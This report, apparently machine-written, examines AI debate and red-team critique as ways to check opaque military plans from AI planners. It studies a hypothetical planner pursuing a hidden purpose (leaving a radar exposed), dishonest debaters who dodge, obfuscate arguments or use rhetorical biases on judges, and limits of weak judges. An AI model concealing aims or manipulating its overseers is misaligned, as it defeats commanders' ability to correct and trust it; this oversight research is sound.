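# Checking opaque military plans by debate between rival AI planners and by red-team critique

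## Opaque plans and the two ways of challenging them

Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help write military plans. Most of the systems now in service summarise documents, draft text and compare options, and staff officers can check their output. A much more capable system could propose a plan that looks stronger than anything the staff had thought of, but whose reasoning neither the staff nor the commander can fully follow. The commander would then have to accept or reject the plan without fully understanding why it was designed that way. It might, for example, serve a purpose other than the one the commander gave.

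In this report, the planner is the AI system that proposes a plan, and the plan is opaque if the commander and staff cannot fully follow the reasons for it, even with every step listed. Debate and red-teaming are two ways to challenge an opaque plan without a full explanation of it. Debate is an idea from AI safety research in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge who is less capable than either. Red-teaming is an older military practice in which a group tests its own side's plans by attacking their assumptions and logic. Both rest on the hope that finding a fault in a plan is easier than understanding all of it.

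### What a plan contains and who approves it

A military plan sets out how to use the available forces to achieve an aim. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides a plan into four parts: ends (the objectives), ways (the sequence of actions that should achieve them), means (troops, equipment and other resources) and risks.

Staffs never know everything they need, so they also write down assumptions. NATO accepts an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Staffs may not assume away a hard problem, such as an awkward enemy capability. If an assumption later proves false, the staff needs a "branch", a variant of the plan for that case.

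Military planning centres on the course of action, which sets out how specific forces will act, in what order and in what area. The staff normally drafts several, and each must pass five tests before the commander sees it. It must be possible with the time, space and resources available, its likely gain must justify the losses, it must be complete, it must differ enough from the others to be a real alternative, and it must accomplish the mission. Officers then work out which forces each remaining course of action needs in each phase, and test it in a wargame against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses.

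The staff recommends the course of action most likely to succeed within the costs and risks the commander will accept. The commander may adopt it, change it, combine it with another or ask the staff for a new one, and should explain the choice and its risks. The next higher commander must approve the resulting concept before the staff can finish the detailed plan. The procedure works only if someone at each level can explain the choice of this plan over others.

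### What armed forces use AI for in 2025 and 2026

Most current planning tools build on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response to requests. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an early trial in which Marine students questioned an experimental model called Hermes about enemy doctrine and regional economics while designing a campaign of deterrence.

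A longer trial followed at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, which ran five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year and gave a few students a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports, from surveys and the vendor's usage records, that students used the tool mostly at the start, while analysing the mission, and mostly for subjects they did not know. One Army artillery officer was much keener on it when the exercise cast him as a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they often found its answers redundant, and throughout the year they tended to ask each other first. The few who kept using it in later steps reported better answers, perhaps because only persistent users were left. Neither the surveys nor the usage records measured whether the plans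 improved.

Denzel (2026), a planner at US Forces Japan, the headquarters for American troops in that country, describes using AI for planning in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. The planners worked largely on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which they reached through a military data platform called Maven, and they tried other models through a service called Ask Sage. The models produced one description after another of the command's role. Each was coherent but broke down in a different place, usually because it favoured one of the command's jobs at the expense of another. The planners eventually advised the commander to give up on a single description and accept three separate roles, each with its own missions. Denzel concludes that AI makes an adequate plan easy to produce, so unresolved choices can go unnoticed beneath an orderly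 structure. This is one officer's testimony with no comparison group, but it comes from real planning work.

Official use has since spread. NATO declared its Maven Smart System fully operational in August 2026, and some 550 people used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, has reached 1.5 million users (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). During the Iran war, technical experts sat with operators at US Transportation Command and prototyped dozens of apps, including AI bots (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes another tool and concerns about how to govern software agents, which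 are programs that carry out chains of tasks on their own.

Two US military projects use AI to help write plans. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a set of planning tools that would go first to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe (DefenseScoop, 2025). Scale AI now advertises a 36% cut in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page it sponsored. In July 2026 the US Army took COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts and compares courses of action, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The Army hopes it will cut planning from days or hours to seconds. "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI", the programme's manager said in Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*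 (2026).

The AI planning described in these accounts is far from superhuman. It offers speed, drafting help and a wider choice of options, but no account describes a system whose plans beat those of an experienced staff, let alone one whose plans experts could not follow. The two fullest accounts are a poor guide to what an AI planner could do in a few years, because they cover older tools and stronger models have since appeared. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, already grants that AI can emulate parts of operational planning, but warns against relying on it uncritically.

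A superhuman plan would also be hard to recognise. Denzel points out that nobody can prove the main judgements in a campaign correct in advance; a plan is at best plausible given assumptions that may not hold. To a commander, a brilliant plan might look very similar to one that is merely persuasive.

### Visible steps, missing reasons

A list of steps includes the options the planner chose but not the ones it rejected. If a plan involves twenty decisions with two options each, such as which of two roads to take or which of two units to hold in reserve, there are just over a million possible plans. The commander receives a description of only one, without the comparisons that would show its advantage over the others.

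Human staffs have the same gap, but colleagues with similar training can usually retrace an officer's reasoning and question the officer about it. An AI planner may weigh far more combinations than any officer could revisit. It can also write a justification on request, but that must be checked too, and it may read well while leaving out the real reason for a choice. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, counts such black-box systems among the sources of blind spots in planning. Denzel saw something similar on a small scale with ordinary models, which fitted an awkward mission to standard doctrine so smoothly that a staff might never notice the misfit.

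In an invented example, enemy forces are besieging a friendly port, and the commander's stated aim is to relieve it. An AI planner proposes sending the relief column by a northern road and estimates the chance of success at 80%. A rival planner, built by a different team, proposes a southern road at 79%. The northern plan also leaves an allied radar site unprotected, because the troops guarding it join the column and nobody replaces them. The plan lists every movement, but the commander's stated aim does not mention the radar.

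If both routes meet the commander's limits on cost and risk, NATO's rule favours the north, since 80 is more than 79. But that one-point difference is almost impossible to check. Detecting it by trial at the usual statistical thresholds (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference) would take roughly 25,000 attempts on each road. A computer could simulate that many, but the result would depend on what the simulation's builders had assumed about roads, weather and the enemy. For practical purposes, the two roads serve the stated aim about equally well, which makes the decision between them a free choice.

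### Error, bad assumption and hidden purpose

Three different things could be wrong with the northern plan, and they call for different evidence.

The plan could contain an honest error, such as an overestimate of the weight that a bridge on the northern road can carry. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report a real case from a game at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team saw the problem thirty minutes into play, and even then one member answered, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its error is weak evidence about newer ones. The team member's deference is harder to dismiss, because officers would have more reason to defer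 to a planner with a better record.

The plan could rest on a bad assumption, a claim that the whole plan depends on but that is weakly argued or supported. The northern plan might assume that the ally will guard the radar with its own troops. Gerber, who served on the red team at US Central Command in 2012–2013, gives two examples from human planning. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended, and that the Assad government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions, which it could do because they were written down, and a critic can attack an assumption without knowing how the planner reached the rest of the plan. An assumption that nobody has written down is much harder to challenge, and to an outsider it may look just like an error.

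Or the plan could have a hidden purpose, an aim that shapes it but that the planner has not stated. In the example, the planner would favour the northern road because it exposes the radar. Every line of the document could still be accurate: the bridge holds, the ally has promised nothing, and the chance of success is 80%. Checking facts and assumptions one at a time would turn up nothing false, because the fault lies in why the planner picked this plan over other good ones.

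None of the military accounts above reports a hidden purpose in an AI system's plan. That worry comes from AI safety research and concerns more capable planners. It matters for the design of a check because pointing out an error may not fix the plan. A mistaken planner should switch to the southern road when shown that the bridge is weak, but one with a hidden aim of exposing the radar has reason to look for another argument for going north, or to propose a southern plan that also leaves the radar exposed. A lopsided plan is not enough to prove such an aim, though. In Denzel's account, the models kept favouring one of the command's roles over another because the mission did not fit any single frame, and nothing suggests a concealed aim. A critic who treated every such imbalance as intentional would raise many false alarms.

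### Rival planners and red teams

In a debate, the two planners in the port example would argue against each other. The southern planner argues that its road is better and criticizes the northern plan, the northern planner replies, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which side is right. The rival has an incentive to point out the radar site, so the judge does not have to discover it alone.

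A red team would critique the same plan without arguing for a road of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 note on red teams, which gives them the job of helping a commander's staff "challenge assumptions" and "mitigate groupthink". In the example, a red team might ask who covers the radar once the column has left, and why the plan needs those troops in particular.

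Soldiers do not use the term "red team" consistently. Gerber separates a red team, which probes its own side's reasoning, from a red cell, which plays the enemy. *A better way to use red teams*, in Armed Forces Journal, similarly distinguishes red-team members who advise the planning group from the "red cell players" of the wargame. The British *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), however, covers red cell activities in an annex as one part of red teaming, and some writers call any small red team a red cell. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, finds that the American services also differ. Marine Corps planning doctrine mentions red teaming 61 times, while the Air Force publication Oren examined gives it two paragraphs, which describe the team as representing the enemy. Cyber units use "red team" for people who test a network's defences.

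A red cell shows how a plan fares against an opponent, but Gerber warns that a plan can do well in a wargame even if its assumptions are false. NATO also tells staffs that wargaming neither validates nor invalidates a course of action. A plan with a hidden purpose must be able to do well too. If the northern road is a good way to relieve the port, the northern plan will keep winning wargames about relieving the port, and the radar will come up only if someone playing the enemy thinks to attack it.

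The closest military example of either check is probably Thunderforge. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several AI agents that critique war plans across different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, early in the project. The agents critique plans made by people, who can explain themselves. It is harder to critique another AI system's plan and look for its purpose as well as its weaknesses.

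## How debate lets a weaker judge check a stronger planner

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The paper compares debate to the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, because that depends on every reply the opponent might make. But if two players of equal strength play on from that move, the amateur can count the score at the end, which is evidence of whether the move was good.

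### One disputed claim at a time

Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems see the same question and each commits to an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening halfway might have chosen wrongly, so the debate should run until one side has no useful reply.

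In the port example, the northern planner claims that its column will relieve the port, and supports this with three sub-claims: the column can carry enough fuel, the enemy cannot block the road in time, and the column will arrive before the garrison runs out of food. The southern planner, acting as critic, accepts the first two and disputes the third. The northern planner must then break its timetable into stages, and the critic disputes the river crossing. The crossing time depends on whether the bridge can carry the heaviest vehicles. An engineer can check this, and the planner that is right about the bridge wins the whole debate.

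It is reasonable to judge a plan by one bridge because the critic chose the bridge. If the main claim is false, and the three sub-claims together would establish it, then at least one of them must be false, and a capable critic will pick a false one. The same holds at every level below. If the main claim is true and the planner defends it honestly, the critic has no false sub-claim to pick. The judge can therefore learn something from the critic's choice about the parts of the argument that nobody discussed. This also means that a critic who drops the bridge and turns to the fuel must lose, because otherwise the debate would never end.

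Debate saves the judge more work as the argument gets larger. If each claim rests on ten sub-claims, there are a million small claims six levels down, and the judge rules on only one of them. Irving and colleagues give an exact example in which one debater states how many primes there are below 2^20 (about a million). The debater must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong, and the opponent points to it. After twenty such halvings, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

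Irving and colleagues then ask which questions debate can settle when the judge can do only quick computations, meaning ones whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can settle only easy questions. If a system offers an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a second system may object, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a move that works against every reply?", and further exchanges add further layers of reply. When the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A commander's question has a similar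 form, since a good plan has to work against whatever the enemy does.

The theorem assumes perfect play, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy. They say that real debates depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they can test only by experiment.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run with people as debaters and judges, mostly about physics problems. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous wording, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To counter ambiguity, for example, they let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who did not know what had been said since. With human debaters, a teammate stood in for the copy. But they found no rule that stopped obfuscated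 arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is composite, so it has smaller factors, but there is no known practical way to find them. The dishonest debater says that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors. Whichever range the honest debater picks, the dishonest one splits it again, and the debate almost always ends on a small range that contains no factor.

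The honest debater can prove the number composite another way, by showing that the quick test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, without saying where. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error but cannot point to it.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is far harder than testing. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. To build one, a debater supports the false conclusion with a sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true, then repeats this at each level. In their formal-logic version, exactly one of the four claims at the second level is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. At the tenth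 level, one of 1,024 claims would be false, so a judge who checked one at random would miss it 99.9% of the time.

An AI planner could end up with such an argument without intending to. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence comes from experience. A planner that had learned from millions of simulated battles might be in the same position. If a staff asked for an argument they could follow, the planner would have to build one that did not match its own grounds for the plan, and perhaps neither it nor its rival could find a mistake in that argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could still trust two kinds of argument, those small enough to search completely and those robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many errors. Each of the later repairs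 develops one of these two kinds.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers the first repair. In the basic form, one debater writes out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other either accepts it or points to a step that does not follow, and the judge rules on that step. The critic no longer faces an endless series of new splits, because the whole argument is written out from the start. An honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

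According to the paper, the problems most important for safety are those in which an AI system proposes a plan and then argues, perhaps at great length, that carrying it out will have the desired result. The northern planner fits this description well. But debate requires the planner to be able to produce its complete argument in terms that people could check if they had the time. Debate would therefore help with a plan that is opaque only because its justification is too long to read, but not with one whose justification the planner cannot put into human terms at all.

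The same paper deals with chance, which Irving and colleagues had left as an open problem. A dishonest debater who describes a simulated battle can choose the outcome of every chance event. It might claim that twenty even chances in a row went the column's way. Each outcome would be plausible, but the probability of all twenty is about one in a million. In the repaired version, the debater must state a probability before each step. Each side then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine the outcome, so neither side controls it. The critic can stop the debate by disputing a probability.

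Settling that dispute can take a lot of human work when the probability concerns human judgement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the protocol with its constants. The judge takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150 times a number K that measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small errors in the probabilities. If K is 1, this is about 20 million samples for one disputed step. Mathematicians often choose constants to make a proof easy, so a practical version might need far fewer. But the rule has to detect errors of about one part in 600, which alone would take hundreds of thousands of judgements. The number of samples is constant only in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the argument.

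### Putting odds on the sub-claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, drop the requirement to write everything out. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims as before. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether that estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and at the last level the judge's own answer shows how far off the estimate was. They first posted the idea in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

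When an estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's sub-claims, the prover, rather than its opponent, has to find the flaw. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it splits that sub-claim in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it exposes, so an obfuscated argument earns it very little.

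The rules also make some correct arguments fail. If a conclusion depends on every one of many sub-claims, the estimator can cast heavy doubt on it by expressing slight doubt about each. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε, for some small number ρ. The rules favor rejecting unstable arguments, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe.

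The proven bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the splits have to be small. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. The guarantee is also an average over many questions. That suits a training method, where a few wrong verdicts do little harm, but a commander with one plan to approve needs a guarantee about that plan.

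### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for each individual question. In its protocol, the first debater splits a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Both sides agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote. The critic can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few sub-claims, in which case the first debater loses at once, or pick a sub-claim at random and continue the debate there.

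Suppose a claim needs the support of a majority of 90 sub-claims, and the debater says that 60 of them support it. If the claim is false, at most 45 sub-claims support it, so the debater is wrong about at least 15 of the 60. A critic who doesn't know which 15 can choose one of the 60 at random and will pick a false one with probability at least 15/60, or 1/4.

If the debater says that only 50 out of 99 support the claim, one false sub-claim among the 50 would overturn the majority, but a random pick would find it only one time in 50. The critic therefore wins by objecting that the argument is fragile, without finding anything false. The paper's rationale for this rule is that people should distrust an argument that relies on vague human judgements and collapses if one of them is wrong.

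They measure fragility with fractional block sensitivity, also written ρ because it captures the same property as the stability condition above. To calculate it, the critic gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is ρ. If the critic uses the weights that give this total and picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to them, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. The value of ρ is 4 in the first example and 50 in the second.

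A debate with d levels needs a lucky pick at each level to catch a false claim, so it succeeds with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Repeating the debate about ρ^d times gives a good chance of catching the claim. A full search of the argument would have to cover q^d small claims, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With 90 sub-claims per split, three levels and a ρ of 4, that means about 64 debates, compared with 729,000 small claims to check in a full search. Raising the chance of catching a false claim to 95% would take 191 debates, each ending in one human ruling on one small claim.

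Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better. If every split in the argument has a ρ of at least 4, any checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human rulings for the same three levels, even if it can see the entire argument and has an honest critic to help. The proof assumes that the checker can ask the human judge questions but cannot see how the judge arrives at answers. A better method would need some knowledge of that process.

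This protocol requires less of the critic than the earlier ones do. Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger debater might lie in ways its opponent could not refute, and suggested using two copies of the same system to keep the sides equal. Independently built planners will seldom be equally capable, but under the 2026 rules a weaker rival could still act as critic because it needs only to understand the structure of the argument.

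Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the rival. They object that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and they show that a single system can prove its result to a judge if the result would still hold with a small share of the human answers wrong. The system first commits to the questions and answers it used, so it cannot change them later, and the judge then spot-checks a few. If the result can tolerate errors in 5% of the answers, the judge needs on the order of 20 checks, ignoring constant factors. But the whole computation has to be explicit from the start, whereas Li and colleagues let the argument unfold during the debate.

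### How little of the debate the judge must read

A long debate might still produce more text than anyone could read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study what they call debate query complexity, the number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to look at to reach the right verdict.

For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper's estimate is around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Again, one debater writes down every step of a computation and the other points to one step. The judge reads the location of that step, the value the first debater gave for it and the two values it depends on. For a computation of a million simple steps, the location takes 20 bits and the values take three. For a trillion steps,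 the total is 43 bits. The judge cannot do much better, because any verdict that depends on every bit of the input requires reading at least the logarithm of its length in bits. Choosing at random what to read saves at most about three bits.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also measures the number of bits, not how hard they are to judge. A staff might settle in an hour whether a bridge holds 60 tonnes but never settle whether the enemy general will counterattack, though the two claims are about equally long.

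### Breaking a military plan into sub-claims

Li and colleagues' calculation for majority votes also works for claims about plans. The table applies it to one level of argument in several invented versions of the port example. The third column gives the chance that a sub-claim picked at random, using the best weights, is false when the main claim is false.

| Main claim, and what the planner says in support | ρ | Chance of hitting a false sub-claim |
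|---|---|---|
| The north succeeds in at least 60 of 100 simulated scenarios; the planner says 80 | 3.8 | 26% |
| The north succeeds in more scenarios than the south; the planner says 80 against 79 | 101 | 1% |
| Fuel, enemy response and timing must all go right; the planner says they will | 3 | 33% |
| Any two of three supply routes are enough; the planner says all three are open | 1.5 | 67% |

The first two rows concern the same plan. Debate can test whether the northern road is good enough, because the claim would fail only if at least 21 of the 80 successes were false. It can hardly test whether the north is better than the south, because a single wrong scenario would remove the lead. A southern planner could object that the comparison is too fragile and would win under these rules. A commander who wants a debate about an opaque plan should therefore ask whether the plan meets a stated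 standard, and should not expect the debate to rank two nearly equal plans.

The third row is probably closest to how staffs argue for a plan. Each part has to work, so ρ equals the number of parts and a random check saves no work compared with a full search. With three parts at each of five levels, both ρ^d and q^d are 243, which is still manageable, but with ten parts at each level they would be 100,000. Reserves and alternatives make a plan much easier to check by debate, as well as safer to carry out. If the plan has three supply routes and needs two, the claim about supply is false only if at least two routes are closed, and closed routes are then easy to find. The rules would count against a surprise attack on a tight timetable even if it were a good plan, because the argument for it fails if any one step does.

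All of this assumes that the claim "the plan will succeed" can be broken into sub-claims, and that everyone accepts the rule for combining them. Even if the sub-claims about fuel, enemy response and timing are all true, the plan can fail because the column's soldiers arrive exhausted. The critic must therefore be free to argue that the list is missing something. Barnes and Christiano allowed for this by letting debaters argue about whether the sub-claims together support the answer. The parts of a plan also affect one another. A faster march uses more fuel and may provoke a different enemy response, so the three sub-claims can each look sound on their own and still be inconsistent.

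The judge must also be right about the smallest claims, which is harder with military plans. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden, and an enemy commander's intentions are often hidden too. Staffs have to fill such gaps with assumptions, and a debate can show that a plan depends on an assumption but not that the assumption is true.

Even rare mistakes by the judge would matter. Suppose a judge gets 5% of the smallest claims wrong, at random, and the commander rejects any plan that loses even one of the 191 debates. The commander would then reject a sound plan more than 99.9% of the time. The commander could instead assess the plan by the share of debates it loses, but a sound plan would lose 5% and a false one might lose only 6.4%. Telling those rates apart would take roughly 1,600 debates at the usual statistical thresholds.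 More debates would not help if the judge always made the same mistake, such as trusting every optimistic figure about bridges.

Even a perfect judge would settle only the question the debaters were given. In the port example, that question is whether the column will relieve the port. Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model of debate that a system can win honestly on the stated question while using the choices that question leaves open to pursue some other aim.

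## What experiments with debate have found

The theorems about debate assume perfect debaters and a judge who rules correctly on small claims. Experiments test debate with actual language models and fallible judges, and nearly all use the same design. Researchers have strong models argue before a weaker judge about questions whose answers the researchers know, then count how often the judge chooses the right answer. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed.

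Some experiments run each debate once and measure the judge's verdict, which is close to what a commander would do with a finished plan. Others use the verdicts as rewards to train the debaters, then measure whether the debaters' answers improve. Debate can succeed on one of these tests and fail on the other.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first clear successes came from reading-comprehension tests in which the debaters could read a short story but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped both human and AI judges in these tests, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) then showed that training models to win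 such debates also made the judge more accurate.

Much of the benefit probably came from the debaters finding the right passage for a judge who could not look it up. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did little better than the judge answering alone. It could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

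The commander can read every step of an opaque plan, so it mostly resembles these later tasks, in which the judge sees everything but has trouble evaluating it. The planner may also have run simulations that the staff have never seen, but the later experiments are still more relevant.

### What makes a critic useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

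The table gives the gain from debate in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
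|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

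Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, so it could add little. Those two judges also checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarise the critic's objection and treat it as evidence, while the other judges tested it.

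When debate worked, it did so mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. For example, the critic might supply an input that made a program fail, and the judge could try it. Nearly all of the reduction came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not match the results of debate, so the benefit there did not come from extra computing alone.

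Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. In the weaker models, the critic had no advantage and the judge also checked less, so the data cannot separate the two. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary of the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge needs some minimum level of capability. One reader commented on the summary that every critic came from the same model family as its judge, so the two might miss the same errors. The researchers thought this likely and planned to test it.

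In the three successful pairings, the judge became about as good as its critic but no better, with their scores ending up within three points of each other. A staff that relied on a critic in this way would probably gain the critic's skill but also miss what the critic misses.

### How well people judge debates

Most of these judges were AI models, but a commander would be a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose the statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterwards. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and went from 51.3% to 48.8%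 in the consultancy group.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its improvement may be a return to chance. The percentages imply about 90 people in that group and 80 in the other, and a nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups of that size could easily be luck. Another group read debates before discussing them, and its accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading them, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate probably helps people with such questions, but it left them wrong about four times in ten. They had some sense of when they were right. About a quarter of the judgments had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were correct.

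The debaters in that experiment were not trying to exploit the reader's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested debates in which one side did. They used AI models to write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to use early framing, logical fallacies, jargon or length. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

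The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an arbitrary rhetorical trick would probably have less effect. But nobody had trained the models to persuade people or adapted the tricks to the individual reader. A planner could be trained to persuade, and one that knew its commander well could adapt its tricks to that commander.

Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, so the debate barely helped them tell which side was truthful. This evidence is limited because the truthful side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and readers may have found the innocent suspects in the second pair more suspicious. Carro, Mester and colleagues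 (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used an AI judge and found an advantage for the second speaker instead. A staff could avoid any advantage from speaking order by having the planners submit each round of statements at the same time.

In the detective study, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict, such as an object at the scene, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Giving judges facts they can check may therefore help, but allowing only a few checks can also make verdicts worse. In a small experiment from 2026, two models argued about invented countries. The judge could not read the description of those countries, but it could ask a third model whether the description supported particular claims. With no questions, the judge chose the dishonest side in 1.9% of 318 debates. The rate was 8.8% with one question, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five.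 In 39 debates with twenty questions, the judge made no mistakes.

Sometimes the third model reported that a true claim was false. In other cases the judge checked a claim that was true but irrelevant, then trusted the side that had made it. In the port example, a staff with time to verify one claim might likewise confirm that the bridge on the northern road will hold, and so trust the whole plan more, even if nobody had disputed the bridge.

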